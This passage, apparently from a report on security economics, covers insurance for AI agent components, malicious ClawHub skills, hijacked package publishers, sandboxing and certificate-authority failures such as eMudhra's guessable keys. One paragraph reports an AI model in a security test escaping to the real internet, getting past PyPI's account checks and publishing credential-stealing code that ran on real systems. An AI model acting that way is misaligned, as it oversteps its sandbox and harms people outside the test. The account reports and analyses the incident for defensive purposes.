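The arrangement also depends on the insurer knowing which publishers do the testing. If it charges everyone the same, a publisher gains nothing from being careful. Insurers therefore ask for specific controls. After heavy losses to ransomware around 2020, many stopped selling cyber cover to companies that let staff log in with only a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's policy for allegedly misstating its use of a second login step, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. An insurer of AI agents could require a list of installed components,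 pinned versions and human approval for payments.

Insurance policies exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder, so component developers cannot usefully insure against theft they commit themselves. Someone else, such as the marketplace or the company that uses the agent, has to hold the insurance against malicious components.

Such companies can't assume that their existing policies will pay. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover, which would apply to almost any claim connected with the use of AI. If a company's agent installs a poisoned skill, its insurer could argue that the loss arose from AI, although an ordinary malicious program might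 have caused the same damage.

Some insurers now sell specialist policies for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected, for example a chatbot whose share of correct answers drops from 95% to 85%. This cover suits faulty tools better than malicious ones, because a skill that copies passwords may still do its visible job as well as expected.

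The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the United States and launched publicly in 2025, concentrates on AI agents and combines insurance, a standard for how companies should secure and test agents, and audits against that standard. An auditor that also bears the losses has a good reason to be strict, but that incentive weakens if other insurers carry most of the risk and the auditor earns its money from selling policies.

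### One component, ten thousand claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $50,000 to a malicious component. If they all use different components, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $5 million, and will very rarely get more than 130. It needs roughly $1.5 million in reserve beyond the expected claims. If investors want 8% a year for providing that money, the annual premium is about $512 per company.

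Suppose all 10,000 policyholders use the same component, which has a 1% chance each year of turning malicious. The average loss is still $5 million a year, but it comes from a $500 million loss in one year out of a hundred. The insurer must have nearly all of that money available every year, which costs about $40 million at 8%. The premium rises to about $4,500, nine times as much for the same average loss.

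Agent components fall between these extremes. Downloads on ClawHub are concentrated in a small share of skills, so one popular skill could lead to many claims. Customers who use different skills may still depend on the same agent, and Plugin4Shell affected four agents at once. An insurer could offer a discount to customers who avoid the most popular components, but less popular ones probably get less scrutiny.

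Insurers saw an example of this in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, which models the cost of such outages, estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of that. The crash did not involve an attack, and CrowdStrike released a fix within hours.

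Insurers protect themselves by limiting what they will pay for one event and by buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers). They also exclude the largest disasters. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that severely damage a country's ability to function. If a government had been behind the XZ Utils backdoor and had used it on that scale, many victims' insurers might not have paid.

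## Hijacked publishers and attackers with nothing to lose

Putting a publisher's reputation or money at stake deters an attacker only if the attacker would be the one to lose it. Some attackers publish from accounts they don't mind losing, and others take over honest publishers' accounts. A few work for governments that could afford to lose any deposit a marketplace is likely to ask for.

### Throwaway accounts on ClawHub

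Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February 2026. Koi judged 341 malicious, and 335 of those appeared to come from a single campaign. The skills posed as useful tools such as wallet trackers and YouTube summarisers, and their documentation included instructions to install another program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot look inside. Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal. The Mac program stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

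OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists 386 malicious skills from seven accounts. One of them, hightower6eu, published 354 of the skills within days, and these had almost 7,000 downloads. The account uploaded 28 copies of one auto-updater, each with different random characters after its name, so removing one copy left 27 others.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites the security firm Antiy, which had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, while Koi's total had reached only 824 by 16 February. Different ways of counting copies may explain some of the gap. Attackers often republish their skills under a new name or author, and *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills, counts each of these copies separately.

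*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) analysed a later, larger snapshot of 66,157 ClawHub skills from 20 April. The researchers' scanner flagged 2,473 of them. The researchers ran these in isolation, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious. Two accounts had published 88% of the malicious skills. By 15 July, the registry still listed only 23 of the 627, of which it labelled 19 malicious and four suspicious.

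It is less clear how long each skill stayed up. ClawHub deleted the hightower6eu account in early February, according to OpenSourceMalware, but most of the skills remained in OpenClaw's public archive on GitHub. The April snapshot may include some of these deleted skills. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* gives a clearer timeline for one case. Snyk found a fake copy of ClawHub's own command-line tool on 2 February, and the listing was gone the next day, but a variant called clawdhub1 was still available and had nearly 100 installs.

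ClawHub then added automated scanning, but some malicious skills still got through. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One, from 17 May, reused the fake installation step from February with a new server behind it. Another contained 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. The security firm JFrog had exposed that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

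To test ClawHub's own scanners, Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 of its skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. Each scanner caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention. That group is broader than malicious skills, so the scanners may do better on malware alone.

### What a ban costs

OpenClaw's rules allow ClawHub to remove listings, revoke access tokens and ban repeat or severe offenders. An established publisher loses all of its users when it is banned, but the owner of a throwaway account has to wait at most a week to start again.

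A limit on uploads would be harder to avoid and would affect few honest publishers. Pandey and colleagues found that the median publisher in their sample had one listing, and only 19 of 2,392 publishers had more than twenty. If new accounts could publish at most two skills, hightower6eu would have needed 177 accounts for its 354 skills. Registering that many is tedious but possible, and the limit would not stop an attacker who needs only one good listing.

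The owner of a throwaway account may be an AI model. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a security test, the model Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet and found instructions that mentioned a nonexistent Python package. It wrote the package with code to steal credentials, opened a PyPI account despite the email and phone checks, and published the package there. In its reasoning, the model treated the setting as a simulation. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had no money, customers or legal identity to lose, but Anthropic did, so the company had a reason to isolate its tests better.

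Throwaway accounts are also a problem outside ClawHub. The security company ESET (2026) scanned 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May and classified more than 3,000 as malicious and 25,000 as suspicious. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the malicious count rose from about 600 during the reporting period. Part of that rise could come from growth in the number of skills. Some of the 3,000 seem to be hacking tools meant for attackers, so the figure overstates how many skills target ordinary users.

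Banning an account also leaves copies of its malware online. ThreatRoundup describes an attacker who had been publishing fake "improved" skills since July 2026. The original account was gone by 26 November, but 487 public repositories still carried the malware, including 413 copies that other users had made.

### Hijacked publishers

On 8 September 2025, the volunteer who maintains chalk and debug, two small JavaScript packages, received an email that looked like a notice from npm. It linked to a fake login page, which captured the maintainer's password and one-time code. The attacker then published poisoned versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The added code changed the destination of cryptocurrency payments made in a browser. Other developers noticed quickly, and the poisoned versions were gone in about two hours. The maintainer apologised publicly,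 and the attacker remained anonymous.

A week later, a worm called Shai-Hulud began to spread through npm. It searched infected computers for publishing tokens, which are passwords that let software upload packages, and used the tokens to publish infected versions of the victims' own packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 of them.

The worm was still causing damage a year later. Trent describes an intrusion at a software company that the security firm Mandiant reported in September 2026. The attacker took over a session of an AI coding assistant, which then recommended a poisoned package to a developer. After the developer installed it, the attacker stole access tokens and released Shai-Hulud, which spread to about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The worm also poisoned a package that the company published, making the company a source of malware for others.

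Agent components have been targets too. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a library that many agents use to call language models. They had stolen the publishing token through a compromised security scanner. PyPI blocked the versions within hours. One developer found the attack when their computer crashed after a tool server in the Cursor editor automatically installed LiteLLM.

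In September 2026, attackers hijacked MemTensor's genuine memory plugin for OpenClaw, according to ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026). They got MemTensor's publishing tokens by exploiting the automated system that builds its releases. The malicious code in three npm versions ran when the agent started or recalled a memory. In a fourth version, on PyPI, it ran as soon as a program loaded the package. The code collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other passwords.

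In all of these attacks, the publisher's stake was at risk, while the attacker risked only what they had spent on the break-in. A good reputation even attracted the attackers, because people update packages they trust without checking them.

### When protecting an account is worth the money

Stakes can still help by giving honest publishers a reason to protect their accounts. Suppose a publisher can spend $5,000 a year on a separate computer for releases and a second person to approve each one. This halves the yearly chance of a hijack from 4% to 2%. If the publisher would lose a stake S in a hijack, the precaution is worthwhile when

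0.02 × S > $5,000

so S must exceed $250,000. More generally, a precaution that costs c and halves a yearly chance h pays for itself when S > 2c / h. Customers may forgive a publisher who was hijacked, so the last column shows how large the stake must be if the publisher would lose only a fifth of it.

| Yearly chance of a hijack without the precaution | Stake needed if a hijack destroys all of it | Stake needed if a hijack destroys a fifth of it |
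|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| 4% | $250,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The author of the bookkeeping skill had $50,000 at stake, including damages. At a 4% risk, the precaution would save the author $1,000 a year on average, so they would not pay $5,000 for it. But if a hijack would cost 2,000 users $300 each, the precaution would save the users $12,000 a year.

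A marketplace could close the gap by requiring a $200,000 bond, which would raise the publisher's stake to $250,000. At 5% interest, the bond would cost the publisher $10,000 a year, twice as much as the precaution. When a marketplace knows which precaution it wants, requiring that precaution, or even paying for it, is cheaper than demanding a bond large enough to make publishers choose it. A bond is more useful when only the publisher knows where the weak points are.

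The marketplace could also take the bond only from hijacked publishers who had skipped the precaution. Taking the precaution would then remove the whole 4% risk of forfeiture, so a stake of $125,000 would be enough. This is fairer to careful publishers, but a publisher who turns malicious could take the precaution, steal, and blame a hijacker. Records showing that the publisher's own security key approved the release would make that story harder to believe.

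### Two-factor login

Requiring people to take a precaution seems to change their behaviour more reliably than having something to lose does, judging by the history of two-factor login. Two-factor login asks for something besides a password, such as a code or a hardware key. If a $50 key halved a 4% annual risk, it would pay for itself in the first year for anyone with more than $2,500 to lose. But GitHub reported in May 2022 that only about 6% of npm users and 16.5% of active GitHub users had turned on two-factor login. Many of the others probably had little to lose, and some may have underestimated the risk.

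GitHub began requiring two-factor authentication for code contributors in 2023, and nearly 95% of those who received the requirement that year complied. PyPI required it for all users from the start of 2024. Anyone who ignored the rule was certain to lose access, while their chance of being hijacked was small.

The requirement annoyed some volunteers. In July 2022, when PyPI announced it for the most heavily used 1% of projects, the developer of the atomicwrites package deleted and re-uploaded the package to get rid of its "critical" label. This removed the old versions, which broke other people's software.

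Two-factor login also stops some hijacks better than others. In a 2019 study of Google accounts, codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. No account with a hardware key fell to phishing, because the key checks the website's address. The maintainer of chalk used two-factor login with typed codes, which a fake page can pass on to the real site. Shai-Hulud avoided the login by stealing tokens. GitHub responded in late 2025 by shortening the life of publishing tokens and moving npm users from typed codes to hardware keys and similar methods.

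### Attackers who work for governments

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The hackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers, and altered the code on Safe's website so that it misbehaved only for Bybit. Even if detection were certain, a stake would have to exceed $1.5 billion to outweigh that gain, and the hackers were risking Safe's stake rather than their own.

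Governments may also hijack free libraries. Google and Microsoft attributed an attack on axios, a JavaScript library with about 100 million downloads a week, to North Korean groups. The poisoned versions stayed on npm for about three hours on 31 March 2026.

A government with its own publisher account could pay the bond. Jia Tan's work on XZ Utils cost about $340,000 by the earlier estimate, so a $200,000 bond would raise the cost of a similar attack by about 60%, and only if somebody discovered it. A bond that grows with the number of users is even weaker against spies, who may need just one victim. A skill with 20 users would need only a $2,000 bond, even if one of them worked for a defence ministry.

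Government attackers care about secrecy because discovery ends their access and may expose methods they use elsewhere. Faster detection therefore makes an attack less valuable to them. Their reputation in the market doesn't matter to them unless they plan to use the same name again.

### Narrowing what a component can reach

Limiting a component's access reduces G, so it works against any attacker, whoever holds the account. The bookkeeping skill needs only one folder and one accounting service, so the agent's maker could run it in a sandbox that lets it read only that folder and connect only to that service. Instead of a bank password, the skill could receive a token that expires after an hour and can add entries but not make payments. Trent recommends similar steps for coding agents, including containers and no direct access to long-lived credentials.

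Suppose such limits reduce the value of what each component could steal to a tenth:

| Example | Full access | A tenth of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from poisoning the bookkeeping skill | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| Chance of detection needed to deter it, with $50,000 at stake | 30% | 3% |
| Bond needed for a newcomer's skill with 2,000 users, at a 50% chance of proof | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Yearly cost of that bond at 5% interest | $10,000 | $1,000 |

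Limits on access can deter even an attacker who uses a throwaway account and has no stake to lose, by making the attack unprofitable. Suppose 2% of hightower6eu's 7,000 downloads each led to a $50 theft. The attacker would take in $7,000, spend perhaps $1,000 on renting malware and $1,000 on labour, and make $5,000. With a tenth of the access and the same expenses, the attacker would take in $700 and lose $1,300.

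That calculation holds only if the malware stays inside the sandbox. The February skills on ClawHub also persuaded people to paste commands into their own terminals, which a sandbox around the agent doesn't protect.

Some misconduct needs no unusual access either. Unit 42 describes a ClawHub skill called money-radar, which gave advice on banks and brokers. Before each answer, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and told the agent to use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the list at any time to promote whatever paid best. The skill needed access to only one web page. Similarly, the postmark-mcp tool sent hidden copies of users' emails through Postmark, which it had to use anyway.

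Limits also don't reduce G in proportion to the access they block. A company's most valuable secrets may be in one folder, and blocking nine other folders wouldn't protect them. If a spy wants a file that the component needs for its work, G stays the same.

### What the limits cost users

A skill that fills in expense claims is more useful if it can find receipts in the user's email, because otherwise the user has to save each one to a folder by hand. Strict defaults would affect many skills. Xiong and Zhang found signs of privileged access, such as running commands or using the network, in 85% of the ClawHub skills they could read. Their rules matched words and web addresses in the text, so fewer skills may need such access.

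*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tests a strict design called CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break its security rules. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard set of agent tests, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

Approving each action takes the user's time, and people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. Suppose a skill has a 0.3% chance each year of stealing $300 from its user. Limits that prevent 90% of the expected loss are worth 81 cents a year, or about a minute and a half of the user's time at $30 an hour. Even one extra approval a month could take more time than that over the year.

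Limits that don't require users to approve each action are less inconvenient. Anthropic reported in 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox reduced approval requests by 84% in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions inside the sandbox. More intrusive limits make sense where more is at risk. If a company's agent could lose $1 million to the same skill, the same limits would be worth $2,700 a year, enough to justify 90 hours of inconvenience.

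## Certificate authorities: what they stood to lose and who bore the harm

Agent marketplaces are new, but the web has depended on the good conduct of certificate authorities since the 1990s. An authority can lose its business if browser makers stop accepting its signatures, and it can be legally liable for harm. Many authorities' failures are on public record and show how well these threats have worked.

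### One signature for any website

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not a stranger who controls the café's wifi. The bank's server presents a certificate, a small file that links the bank's web address to its encryption key. To get one, the bank proves to a certificate authority that it controls the address, for example by placing a code from the authority on its website. The authority then signs the certificate with its private key.

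The browser accepts that signature if it leads back to a root certificate on the browser's list. Authorities usually sign intermediate certificates with their root keys, and sign website certificates with the intermediates' keys. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run the main root programs, which decide whose roots go on the lists. Much other software copies Mozilla's list.

Any authority a browser accepts can sign a certificate for any address. Even if a bank chooses the most careful authority, an attacker who tricks or breaks into a different one can get a certificate for the bank's address. Suppose a browser accepts 50 authorities, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an attacker obtain a false certificate. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. If the bank's own authority halved its risk, the total would fall only to 39.2%. The bank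 can publish a list of the authorities that may sign for it, but a thief who has an authority's key can ignore that list.

In September 2025, Cloudflare (2025) reported that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's service for looking up websites. Fina issued them between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them, and an attacker would also have had to intercept the traffic of users whose software trusted Fina. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, attackers can search public certificate logs to find authorities with a record of mistakes and pick the weakest.

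### Site owners pay, visitors bear the risk

The site owner chooses the authority and pays for the certificate. Visitors have no contract with the authority and seldom know its name. If a criminal uses a false certificate to steal a visitor's bank password, the visitor or the bank bears the loss, though neither may have dealt with the authority whose key signed the certificate.

A certificate from a careless authority works just as well for the site owner as one from a careful authority, so by Akerlof's reasoning competition should favour authorities that save money on checks. *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain* (2013), by Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues, used a large collection of certificates from across the web and found no such race to the bottom. A few companies dominated the market, prices varied widely and there was little price competition. The researchers' follow-up article,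 *Security Collapse in the HTTPS Market* (2014), put the combined share of Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo at about three quarters.

Large customers may have paid high prices for support and management tools, or for an authority that browsers were unlikely to drop, rather than for better security. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives certificates away, now serves more than half of all websites. Like the author of a free skill, it has no price premium to lose, but its sponsors would probably leave if browsers stopped accepting its certificates.

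Site owners will leave an authority if browsers stop accepting its certificates. V is therefore large for an authority that earns its income from certificates, but browser makers control V. Visitors' interests affect the authority mainly through browser makers.

### DigiNotar's bankruptcy

DigiNotar was a small Dutch authority whose customers included the Dutch government. In June 2011 an intruder entered its network, and in July used its systems to create more than 500 false certificates. One of them worked for Gmail and most other Google services. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it had found, but did not disclose the break-in.

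The public found out about the DigiNotar breach at the end of August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of authorities allowed to sign for Google. The security firm Fox-IT counted about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, whose users had encountered the fraudulent Google certificate. Whoever intercepted those connections could have read the users' email. Fox-IT also found outdated software and a weak password that gave access to every server that issued certificates, although DigiNotar had passed its outside audits.

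Browser makers stopped accepting any DigiNotar certificates within days. The Dutch government took over DigiNotar's operations, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, about three weeks after the news broke. Its American parent, VASCO, had bought it that January for about €10 million.

There is no public record of any payment to the Iranian users. If each of the 300,000 addresses had represented one person with a €100 claim, the claims would have totalled €30 million, three times DigiNotar's purchase price. The bankrupt company could not have paid that, and its parent was a separate company. The parent lost its whole investment, but the victims' only benefit from that loss was protection from further false certificates.

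### Distrust without a known victim

In later cases, browser makers acted before anyone could show harm to visitors.

In 2015 the Chinese authority WoSign bought StartCom, an Israeli authority known for its free certificates, without telling the root programs. In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated signing method. WoSign had also issued a certificate for GitHub's main address to someone who had proved control of only one page there. Apple, Google and Mozilla stopped accepting new certificates from both companies, and StartCom announced in November 2017 that it would close. Customers had to replace certificates that still worked, and there is no sign that either company compensated them.

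Backdating was a deliberate breach, and WoSign presumably did it to keep customers who weren't ready for the new method. The gain was small compared with the whole business, so WoSign must have thought the chance of discovery was very low.

Symantec's case was mostly about poor supervision. In 2015 it issued test certificates for addresses it had no right to sign for, including Google's. In 2017 researchers found more, and it emerged that Symantec had let outside partners issue certificates without properly checking their work. Google questioned at least 30,000 certificates, while Symantec said only 127 were wrong. Google and Mozilla decided to phase out all certificates from Symantec's old systems by October 2018. Nobody is known to have used the improperly issued certificates to attack website visitors.

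Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a rival, for $950 million in cash and about 30% of DigiCert's shares. Symantec had bought the core of that business from VeriSign in 2010 for about $1.28 billion. The distrust ended Symantec's role as an authority, but the customer list kept much of its value because DigiCert could issue replacement certificates, which it did free of charge.

Entrust, a Canadian-American authority whose customers included many banks and governments, lost Google's trust in 2024 after years of broken commitments. It had issued about 26,000 certificates without a required piece of information, then did not revoke them by the deadline, arguing that doing so would disrupt its customers. The omission put nobody at risk, but Google objected to the pattern because an authority that delays revoking harmless certificates might also delay revoking dangerous ones. Chrome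 stopped accepting new Entrust certificates in November 2024, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in 2025.

Google decided that Chrome would reject certificates issued after July 2025 by Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telephone company, and Netlock, a Hungarian certificate authority. It cited compliance failures and unkept promises over the previous year. The threat of losing Chrome's trust had probably mattered less to Chunghwa than to Netlock, because certificates brought in a tiny part of Chunghwa's revenue.

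In these four cases, customers bore most of the harm, in the hours they spent replacing certificates. Most got a replacement certificate or could keep using the old one until it expired, but there is no record that anyone paid them for their time.

### eMudhra's eight guessable keys

eMudhra's case began with an error in a secure procedure. The company is India's largest issuer of digital certificates. According to MK, in *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*, it won the browser makers' trust in 2018 with the help of its work for the Indian government's digital services.

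On 30 April 2025, eMudhra held a key ceremony, the scripted procedure that authorities use to create important keys. It was supposed to produce eight strong keys inside tamper-resistant devices, for use in intermediate certificates. eMudhra's account appears in Korgaonkar (2026), *eMudhra tanks 20%; why IT-enabled services stock sank in Wednesday's trade?*. A step that encrypts and then decrypts keys produced a second, weak set, and the company published the certificates for that set.

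Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, explains how weak eMudhra's keys were. A private key is a number, d, and the public key is d × G, where G is a fixed point on a curve that everyone uses. Multiplying is easy, but working backwards from the public key to d is impractical if d is a random 384-bit number. eMudhra's eight private keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Anyone could find them by computing 1 × G, 2 × G and so on, and comparing each result with the public keys. That takes at most 255 steps, and Helme recovered all eight on a laptop in less than a second.

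The keys passed every routine check because a public key made from the number 4 has a valid form. Two annual audits missed the problem. Sectigo, one of the largest authorities, also signed the eight intermediates in May 2025, so software that trusted Sectigo's root accepted them too.

The dates below combine Helme's account with those of *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), the Chrome and Firefox teams and the press.

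| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2025 | eMudhra creates the eight intermediates |
| May 2025 | Sectigo signs them as well |
| 17 October 2026 | A researcher reports the keys, and Chrome and Firefox block them |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them, and other software makers learn of the problem |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them, and Google and Mozilla tell the public |
| 21 October | eMudhra's shares fall by 20% |
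| 22 October | eMudhra announces its exit, and the shares fall by another 20% |
| Early November | Google announces that Chrome will reject new certificates from eMudhra's remaining root |

The researcher, known as Wayne, proved possession of the eight keys by signing a message with each: "We have a problem here - Wayne". According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), the report reached Chrome's team at 18:05 UTC on a Saturday. Jackson writes for Mozilla in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that its report arrived at 20:06 and that Firefox had blocked the certificates by 22:59. Neither browser needed an update or a restart.

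eMudhra revoked the intermediates within 14 hours of discovery. Its explanations played down the problem. The company said that somebody could possibly reverse-engineer the keys with "AI-assisted techniques", though a short loop on a laptop was enough. It also stressed that nobody had broken into its systems, which was true, but nobody had needed to. The keys had effectively been public for more than 17 months.

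### Who bore the cost of the weak keys

No one can know whether anyone used the keys. eMudhra says it never issued a website certificate from the eight intermediates, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). Helme reports Google's argument that a forged certificate could not have worked in Chrome by default, because Chrome accepts only certificates that appear in the public logs and the logs contained none from these intermediates. This is good evidence that users of the main browsers were safe.

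Other software had less protection. Helme points out that many command-line tools and programming languages, including git and package managers, check neither the logs nor revocations by default. Developers use these tools to download agent components, so an attacker who could intercept a developer's connection could have posed as the server and sent a malicious component, through no fault of the publisher. Two of the eight intermediates were for signing programs, which added the risk of malware with a trusted signature.

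Cloudflare warned that an attacker could forge a certificate for any domain and use it to read or alter traffic (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*). Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that the clean-up would be slow, because dozens of products carry their own lists of trusted roots and most organisations don't know where those lists are. The intermediate certificates would not have expired until April 2040.

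The makers of operating systems and programming languages had to issue updates for a fault they had not caused, and their users had to install them. Mozilla removed the root from its list to protect other software that uses the list, and warned that users of that software would be unable to reach some servers until those servers changed certificates. EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) reports eMudhra's first estimate that customers had to move about 30,000 certificates. If each took an hour of work at $50, the customers' time alone was worth $1.5 million. eMudhra offered them free replacement certificates through partners, according to EconoTimes' *eMudhra Board Decides to Exit SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Weak Keys* (2026). There is no sign that anyone else was compensated.

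On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global website certificate business, which brought in about 1% of its revenue. Its chairman said the business drew attention out of proportion to its size. India's technology ministry opened an investigation. Officials said that the effect on Indian websites was limited and temporary, and that eMudhra's digital signatures for Indian users were not affected (IANS, *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory*, 2026).

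Google did not think an exit was enough. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) says that eMudhra's answers to questions about how it handled keys had not ruled out further risk. Chrome would therefore reject certificates from eMudhra's other root that first appeared in the logs after 16 November, while older ones would keep working. Mozilla's public record of the incident, *Private key compromise of eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, links to an earlier fault in which eMudhra published revocation lists with invalid signatures.

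### What eMudhra had at stake

eMudhra's shareholders lost far more than the certificate business was worth. The shares closed in on ₹431.55 on 21 October after a 20% fall, which implies about ₹539 the day before. On 22 October they fell to ₹345.25, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw* (2026). That is a loss of 36% in two days, over a business that earned 1% of revenue. The Sentinel's *eMudhra Shares Plunge 37% in Two Sessions Following Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) gives a similar figure. The shares had already been falling for a month, so other worries may have contributed.

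Investors probably feared that banks and governments would hesitate to buy identity products from a company that had published the number 4 as a secret key. One product's failure can damage a company's whole reputation, as in the theory of umbrella branding. Moneycontrol's *eMudhra Share Price* (2026) reports that the rating agency ICRA left the company's credit rating unchanged but added a caution.

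V was therefore large, perhaps a third of the company's value, and it still did not prevent the error. eMudhra saved nothing by publishing weak keys. Its managers didn't know about the fault, and a penalty can influence only decisions that people know they are making. The threat of a penalty could have persuaded them to spend more on checking the ceremony, but they would have seen little reason to if they judged the stakes by the revenue the business brought in.

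Testing the finished keys would have taken almost no effort. eMudhra, its auditors, Sectigo and the root programs could each have done it, and any of them might reasonably have assumed that another had. As with two-factor login, requiring the test would do more to prevent such failures than increasing the penalty.

### What usually goes wrong

eMudhra's case is extreme, but mistakes are the normal cause of failures in this industry. Serrano, Hadan and Camp (2019), in *A Complete Study of P.K.I.*, collected more than 1,300 reported incidents at certificate authorities and studied 379 of them in detail. About a quarter came from software bugs. Nearly a fifth came from authorities that misread the rules or didn't know them, and roughly one in seven from business decisions that put sales or convenience above the rules.

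The researchers also identified repeat offenders, only some of which had lost the browser makers' trust. The figures cover only reported incidents, so authorities that look hard for their own faults and publish them may appear worse than those that don't. Authorities also find it easier to admit to bugs than to greed. Within those limits, the study suggests that the threat of losing V addresses carelessness and misunderstanding much more often than dishonesty.

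### Are large authorities too big to fail?

When browsers stop trusting an authority, its customers' websites stop working until they replace their certificates, and visitors blame the browser. Asghari and colleagues argued that this protects the largest authorities and gives site owners who want to avoid outages a reason to choose them.

Suppose that replacing a certificate in an emergency costs its owner $50, and that leaving a weak authority on the list for a year would cause $5 million of harm on average. Immediately dropping an authority with 30,000 certificates would cost $1.5 million, so the browser maker should do it. Dropping one with 30 million would cost $1.5 billion, so the threat to do it isn't credible. But if browsers accept existing certificates until they expire, owners replace them when they would have renewed anyway, and the cost per certificate falls close to zero.

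| Authority | Size | Main failure | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo, 2011 | One of the three largest | Attacker got nine false certificates through a reseller | Kept working, except for the nine |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Small | Intruder issued hundreds of false certificates | Stopped working within days |
| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | Medium | False dates and a hidden takeover | Worked for up to about a year |
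| Symantec, 2017 | Over 30% of the web's certificates in 2015 | Poor supervision of partners | Worked for up to 15 months |
| Entrust, 2024 | Small share, large customers | Repeated compliance failures | Work until they expire |
| Chunghwa and Netlock, 2025 | Small | Repeated compliance failures | Work until they expire |
| eMudhra, 2026 | About 30,000 certificates to move | Guessable keys | Stop working under one root, work until they expire under the other |

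Comodo and DigiNotar are the strongest evidence for the theory that size protects a certificate authority. Attackers obtained false certificates from both in the same year, and only DigiNotar, the smaller one, went out of business. But Comodo revoked the nine certificates quickly and disclosed the attack within about a week, while DigiNotar kept quiet and could not say what the intruder had issued. A browser maker that ignored size might also have kept trusting Comodo and dropped DigiNotar.

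The other cases fit the theory poorly. Netlock was tiny and got the same gentle treatment as Entrust. How abruptly browsers acted seems to depend mainly on whether an attacker could have had the keys. Symantec's size did get it more time, because Google softened its first proposals after Symantec and its customers objected, but Symantec still lost its place on the lists.

A country's dependence on a certificate authority can also delay action against it. In 2011 Microsoft held back its update blocking DigiNotar's certificates in the Netherlands for about a week at the request of the Dutch government, whose own websites relied on them.

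The theory has not been tested at today's scale. In 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug that affected about 3 million certificates. The rules required it to revoke them within days, but it revoked about 1.7 million and left the rest because revoking them would have broken too many websites. Browser makers accepted this, though four years later they dropped Entrust for, among other things, missing a similar deadline. Let's Encrypt had reported the bug promptly, its certificates lasted only 90 days, and it had no pattern of broken promises. Still, a browser seems very unlikely to reject more than half of the web overnight, however serious the fault.

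The position of Sectigo, formerly Comodo CA, in the eMudhra case shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Chrome and Mozilla removed eMudhra's root, but nobody proposed removing Sectigo's, through which browsers had also trusted the weak keys. Removing it would have broken many more sites, and it wasn't necessary because browsers could block the eight intermediates directly. Still, this means an authority can vouch for another and lose little when that goes wrong.

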